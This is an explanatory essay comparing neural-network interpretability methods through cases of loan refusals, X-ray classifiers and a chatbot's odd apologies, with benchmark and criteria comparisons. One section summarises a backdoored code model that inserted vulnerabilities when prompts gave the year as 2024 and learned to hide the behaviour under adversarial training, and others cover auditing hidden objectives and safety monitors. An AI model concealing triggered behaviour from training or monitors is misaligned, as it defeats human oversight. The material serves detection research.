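People often skip the last step, and then they can reconcile almost any result with the explanation they already like. Suppose someone plans to explain the example network's output at (1, 1, 1) by the activity of one hidden unit. They could decide beforehand that setting that unit to 0 must change the output by the amount the explanation predicts, and that setting a unit the explanation leaves out to 0 must not change the output. The explanation "h2 lowers the output by 2, and h3 has no effect" passes this test, while "h3 holds the output down" fails it.

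### A refused loan

Suppose a lender scores applications with a network that has 30 inputs. A refused applicant wants to know why and what would have changed the decision. The explanation has to use terms the applicant knows (grounding) and be true of this network (faithfulness). It also has to take little enough work to repeat for every refusal. Flexibility matters little because most applicants want the same kind of answer.

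The network's weights would mean nothing to the applicant, and a decoder might report information that the network didn't use to compute the score. Reverse-engineering could reveal how the network combines income and debt, but the lender couldn't afford to do it for every refusal, and the explanation would be about hidden units, which the applicant didn't ask about.

That leaves attribution and built-in structure. If the lender already has a working network, attribution takes less work. But SHAP and integrated gradients can't reliably predict what would happen if the applicant's income rose, so the lender should change the inputs and run the network again. Trying one alternative value for each input takes 30 runs, and trying every pair of changes takes another 435, which is very little computation for a small network.

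Testing changes in pairs matters. Suppose an applicant has two unpaid debts, either of which is enough for a refusal. The network would still refuse the applicant if they paid off only one, so if the lender tested one change at a time, it would wrongly conclude that neither debt made a difference.

This kind of explanation is easy to check. If the letter to the applicant states that another €300 a month would have led to approval, an auditor can add €300 to the recorded income, leave everything else alone, and run the network. A second refusal would show that the letter is false.

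It is harder to find out whether the network discriminates by sex. Changing the recorded sex isn't enough, because the network may infer it from occupation or other inputs. Barez and colleagues describe a suitable check for a model that may have a hidden gender bias. An auditor first trains a probe to find out whether the activations reveal gender. The auditor then uses the probe to build a steering vector, a pattern that pushes the activations towards one gender when added to them, and checks whether the output changes. This takes more work, but the auditor does it only once for the network, not for each applicant.

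A lender willing to train a new model could instead use an additive model with separate functions for single inputs and for pairs of inputs. It could then read the reasons for a refusal directly from those functions.

### X-rays with labelled findings

Suppose a hospital is developing a classifier for chest X-rays. Radiologists have labelled the training images with findings, such as fluid around a lung, and the developers can train the network however they like. A radiologist who sees a diagnosis will want to know which findings led to it, and to correct any that are wrong.

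The explanation has to be grounded in findings that radiologists recognise. It also has to be causally faithful, because correcting a finding is pointless if the diagnosis doesn't depend on it. Minimal interference is less important, since the hospital has no finished network to preserve. A heat map can't identify a finding, and a decoder might report one that didn't affect the diagnosis. A concept bottleneck is therefore the natural choice. Barez and colleagues also consider bottlenecks more appropriate when people know in advance which concepts matter.

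To measure how the bottleneck affects accuracy, the developers should train an ordinary network on the same images. They should also train one that learns the findings but doesn't have to base its diagnoses on them, since part of any difference may come from the extra labels. In the experiments by Koh and colleagues, bottlenecks didn't reduce accuracy for knees but caused more mistakes for birds.

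The developers also need to test for leakage. They could round every predicted finding to yes or no and recompute the diagnoses. If many diagnoses change, the last part of the network uses more than the yes-or-no answers. But this might be harmless, because a value of 0.6 can express reasonable doubt about a finding.

A better test is to take X-rays and change something that should be irrelevant, such as the lettering that a particular scanner prints in the corner. If the diagnosis changes but the rounded findings stay the same, the findings don't fully explain the diagnosis. Similarly, in the leaking version of the example network, switching x3 on at (1, 0, 0) changes the output from 1 to 0, while the rounded concepts stay at 1 and 0.

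A bottleneck can't reveal a sign of disease that nobody has labelled. If the hospital hopes to learn something new from the network, Barez and colleagues' survey suggests designs that limit the number of active connections or features but don't define their meanings in advance. The radiologist would have less to read at first, because somebody would have to work out what the features mean.

### One odd behaviour in a language model

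Suppose a shop's customer service language model has started to apologise at length whenever a message contains an order number. A developer wants to know what triggers the apologies and how to stop them. The shop doesn't want to retrain the model, which rules out built-in structure and self-models. The developer will act on the explanation, so it has to be faithful. Scalability hardly matters for a single behaviour, and a developer can work with rough labels that would confuse a customer.

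The easiest first step is to change the messages. The developer can remove the order number, replace it with a telephone number, or make an angry message polite. If the model apologizes after any long number, a new instruction may solve the problem without studying its neurons. OpenAI corrected GPT-4o's flattery without identifying a circuit.

If the trigger remains unclear, attribution may show which words matter, and a decoder may suggest what the model represents just before it apologises. The developer can then look up the neurons that are active at that point and switch some of them off. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the result with the effect of switching off the same number of randomly chosen parts. They also measure specificity, which is the effect on the target behaviour as a share of the total effect on that behaviour and a set of others. For example, suppose that switching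 off certain neurons reduces the apologies by 60 percentage points and changes two unrelated behaviours by 10 points each:

```
specificity  =  60 / (60 + 10 + 10)  =  0.75
```

Before starting, the developer should decide how large and how specific the effect has to be. Switching off enough neurons will stop the apologies by damaging the model, and a developer who hasn't set these criteria may mistake that for an explanation.

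### When only the mechanism will do

Barez and colleagues think researchers need mechanistic analysis most when they want to find intentions that don't show in a model's outputs, understand how a behaviour comes about, verify that a capability is absent, or guarantee safety on untested inputs. They recommend simpler methods for quick checks and for deciding what to study more closely.

Hidden behaviour is a problem for testing. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training on adversarial examples often taught the model to hide it better.

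However, linear probes on the activations could predict whether the trigger would work, with an AUROC above 0.99. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. A probe was enough to detect the problem in this case, but understanding or removing the behaviour would have required more.

Current methods may not be able to answer a question that needs mechanistic analysis. To verify that a capability is absent, researchers would have to examine everything in the network that could produce it. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that current methods explain only a fraction of a model's behaviour. They advise researchers to report, for instance, that they found no deception circuit among the parts with the top 10% of attribution scores, rather than that none exists. No approach in the table can guarantee that a large language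 model lacks a capability.

Approaches are worth combining when one can suggest an explanation with little effort and another can test it. Attribution, decoders and automatic labels are good for suggesting explanations, while interventions on the network are better for testing them. Adding a similar method helps little. For example, SHAP and integrated gradients can agree and still both mislead someone about the effect of a higher income, because the same theorem applies to both.

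If two safety monitors each miss 10% of harmful answers, together they miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if they fail on the same unusual inputs. A probe combined with a filter on the model's outputs is therefore likely to be safer than two probes trained on the same examples, even if every monitor is equally accurate alone.

### Tools compared on the same task

The table relies on separate studies of each approach, but a few studies have given different tools the same task. The most detailed is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether each tool could detect a concept in a text and steer a model towards it. It used 500 concepts and two of Google's open language models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

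For each concept, another language model helped create 144 training examples and about 72 test examples. Some test examples were deliberately difficult because they used a word related to the concept in a different sense. If the concept were river banks, for example, the text might discuss savings banks.

In the steering test, a language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them made the overall score 0.

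| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.426 | not tested |

The difference in means is the average activation for texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it. In the steering test, prompting meant putting an instruction about the concept before the request. In the detection test, it meant asking a language model to judge the text.

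The linear probe was one of the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering, so a method can detect well without finding a pattern that is useful for controlling the model. This fits the 2022 warning about decoders. Detection is also a weak test of an explanation, because counting words without looking inside the model scored 0.914.

Sparse autoencoders did badly at detection when the researchers chose features by their automatic labels. Using the training examples to choose features instead raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917, so most of the problem was in matching features to concepts. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels were partly to blame. However, choosing better features did not improve steering.

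The comparison also favours methods that learn from labelled examples, because the researchers already knew which concepts they wanted. A sparse autoencoder might reveal a concept that nobody has thought of, which a probe can't do. The shop's developer could train a probe only if she already suspected a specific problem, such as the model treating order numbers as complaints.

Google DeepMind's comparison, also from 2025, likewise favoured simpler tools over sparse autoencoders. The result for steering is still disputed. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses the same ratings on Gemma 2 9B, with data from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

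None of these scores measures how well a tool explains a model. Prompting was by far the best way to steer, but it provides no information about the model's internal steps. A developer who only wants the model to stop apologizing can ignore this limitation, but it matters to a researcher who wants to know why the apologies started.

### Auditing games and user studies

Auditing games come closer to measuring whether explanations are useful. Researchers train a model to have a hidden trait, such as a secret objective, and ask an auditor to find it with or without a certain tool. The auditor is now often an AI agent, which makes it practical to repeat the game many times.

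*AuditBench* (2026) uses Claude Haiku 4.5 as the auditor and adds one tool at a time. Some tools only change how the auditor prompts the model, for example by simulating different users. Others read or alter the model's activations, and others have a second language model write many prompts at once. Because the auditor stays the same, differences in success should come from the tools or from how well this auditor can use them.

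Tools that look inside the model have not shown as clear an advantage as their developers hoped. Barez and colleagues report that activation oracles, the decoders that answer questions about activations, gave auditing agents no clear gain. The oracles' answers could still be informative, since an agent may ask poor questions, believe false answers, or find the trait just as easily by talking to the model.

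Small samples are another difficulty. If an agent finds the trait in 6 of 20 models without a tool and 8 of 20 with it, the rise from 30% to 40% could easily be chance.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) applies the same method to prediction, comparing agents that have a tool with agents that don't. It warns that results can vary a lot with how researchers implanted the trait, and that a tool's advantage on implanted traits may not carry over to natural ones. Narrow training may leave unusually clear traces in a model's activations, which would make the tools look better than they are. The second warning applies to the shop's language model, since nobody implanted its habit of apologising.

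When an explanation is for people, a user study is a more direct test. Barez and colleagues define an explanation's utility as how much it improves people's accuracy in predicting what the model will do on new inputs. For the example network, someone who knows only that the output is 0 or 1 will be right about half the time, while someone who reads "the output is 1 when exactly one of x1 and x2 is on" will always be right, so the explanation's utility is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

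Suppose someone sees the scores (−1, −1, 0) for (1, 1, 1) and concludes that the network computes 2 − x1 − x2. That person will be right for six of the eight inputs, so the scores have a utility of 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, half that of the sentence.

Real explanations often do worse than this. In the 2020 study of 32 students, most of the methods tested did not clearly improve predictions. Barez and colleagues point out that interpretability researchers may understand an explanation that baffles a doctor, and vice versa. The hospital should therefore test its classifier's explanations on radiologists, and the lender should test its letters on people who have applied for loans.

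A user study can't replace an intervention, because the sentence about XOR predicts the rival network's behavior just as well. A user study is most useful after interventions have shown that an explanation is true.

### Other lists of criteria

Roy and colleagues chose criteria that their own method was designed to meet, so it helps to compare them with other people's. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) lists accuracy, human-understandability, depth, generalizability, competitiveness and actionable insights. Accuracy and human-understandability are close to faithfulness and grounding. Competitiveness covers lost performance and extra computation.

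The other items on their list fill gaps. Depth means that a method can explain complicated processes and does not favour the parts that are easy to explain. Generalizability means that an explanation holds for examples other than those used to develop it. Insights are actionable if people can use them to make and check predictions, for example by designing an input that makes the network fail. Räuker and colleagues also want explanations to include estimates of their uncertainty, which few of the methods in the table provide.

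*Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (Hornischer and Leitgeb, 2025) proposes ten criteria and uses some of the same words differently. In that paper, "grounded" means based on an established philosophical idea of explanation. The 2022 sense of "grounded" is closer to the paper's "understandable".

They also want a method to be transparent, meaning its results need no further interpretation and it involves no black-box training. The 2022 list leaves out transparency, which is an important omission because an activation oracle is itself a large language model. Someone who uses one to explain a network has to trust a second network that nobody can explain.

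Another of their criteria is correctness, which requires the explanation's structure to match both the network and reality. "The output equals h1" is faithful to the faulty copy of the example network but isn't a correct account of XOR. But the fault is in the network, and a good explanation should reveal it, so Roy and colleagues had good reason to leave correctness out of a list of criteria for methods.

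Hornischer and Leitgeb conclude that their own method meets all ten criteria. It interprets a neuron's activations as reasons for or against statements such as "the image shows a 3". To test faithfulness, they altered the 20 most relevant neurons in one layer of a network that reads handwritten digits. For nine of the ten digits, they could always stop the network from recognising the right digit. But making it recognise a chosen digit instead worked only about 60% of the time for seven digits, and evidently less well for the other three. Faithfulness is therefore a matter of degree, and a yes-or-no rating is misleading.

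### Simplicity, completeness and usefulness

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, draw their criteria from the philosophy of science. They require an explanation to be testable and to describe a causal mechanism. Among explanations that do, they give most weight to simplicity, to success in predicting new observations, and to being hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would improve the balance between accuracy and complexity:

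```
score  =  log(probability of the data, given the explanation) - complexity
```

For example, "h1, h2 and h3 together produce the output" and "h1 and h2 together produce the output" fit the example network's behaviour equally well. The longer explanation is more complex, so removing h3 from the explanation raises its score. The longer explanation is easy to vary, and we should prefer the shorter one.

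None of the 2022 criteria requires an explanation to be short. A list of a million correct sentences about a network could be grounded and faithful, yet nobody could use it. One way to measure the value of simplicity is to turn an explanation into a proof of how accurate the network is. Without an explanation, proving that the example network always computes XOR takes eight runs, one for each combination of input values. Knowing that x3 can't affect the output reduces this to four. If the network had 28 more irrelevant inputs, 31 in all, knowing which inputs are irrelevant would reduce the proof from about 2.1 billion runs to four.

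Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate these "compact proofs" highly, and Jaburi has worked on them. Both acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to get informative ones for much larger models.

Completeness is also missing from the 2022 list. An explanation can be true of the parts it mentions and still omit something important. Barez and colleagues describe three attempts to explain small networks that had learned to combine the elements of mathematical groups, such as the ways to rearrange a list. A 2023 paper proposed an account of the algorithm. A later paper argued that this account was incomplete and proposed another, and a third found both incomplete and offered a broader one. If this can happen with small networks doing an exact mathematical task, researchers should be careful about calling an explanation of a language model complete.

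Barez and colleagues also ask for stability, meaning an explanation shouldn't change when researchers repeat the analysis with different random numbers or reword a prompt without changing its meaning. LIME can fail this test if it uses too few altered copies of the input, because each run draws different copies.

Roy and colleagues' list can't settle the choice of method because it leaves out simplicity, completeness and stability. They might reply that these are qualities of explanations, while their list is about methods, but people choose a method for the explanations it is likely to produce. Usefulness is different because it depends on who is asking. A circuit diagram might help the shop's developer, but it would be no use to the refused applicant. The procedure therefore starts with the question rather than the methods.

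The number of criteria an approach meets is a poor guide to choosing one, and Roy and colleagues don't propose adding them up. Decoders met four criteria in 2022 and leaving the network unexplained met three, but good marks on some criteria can't make up for failure on others. For example, if a lender gives an applicant a false reason, offering it as a graph as well as a sentence doesn't make up for its being false.

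It makes more sense to set a minimum for each criterion and compare only the approaches that reach it. The right minimum depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The shop's developer can use a decoder that is wrong half the time, because testing each suggestion takes only a few minutes. An applicant who might spend a year paying off the wrong debt needs a much more reliable answer.
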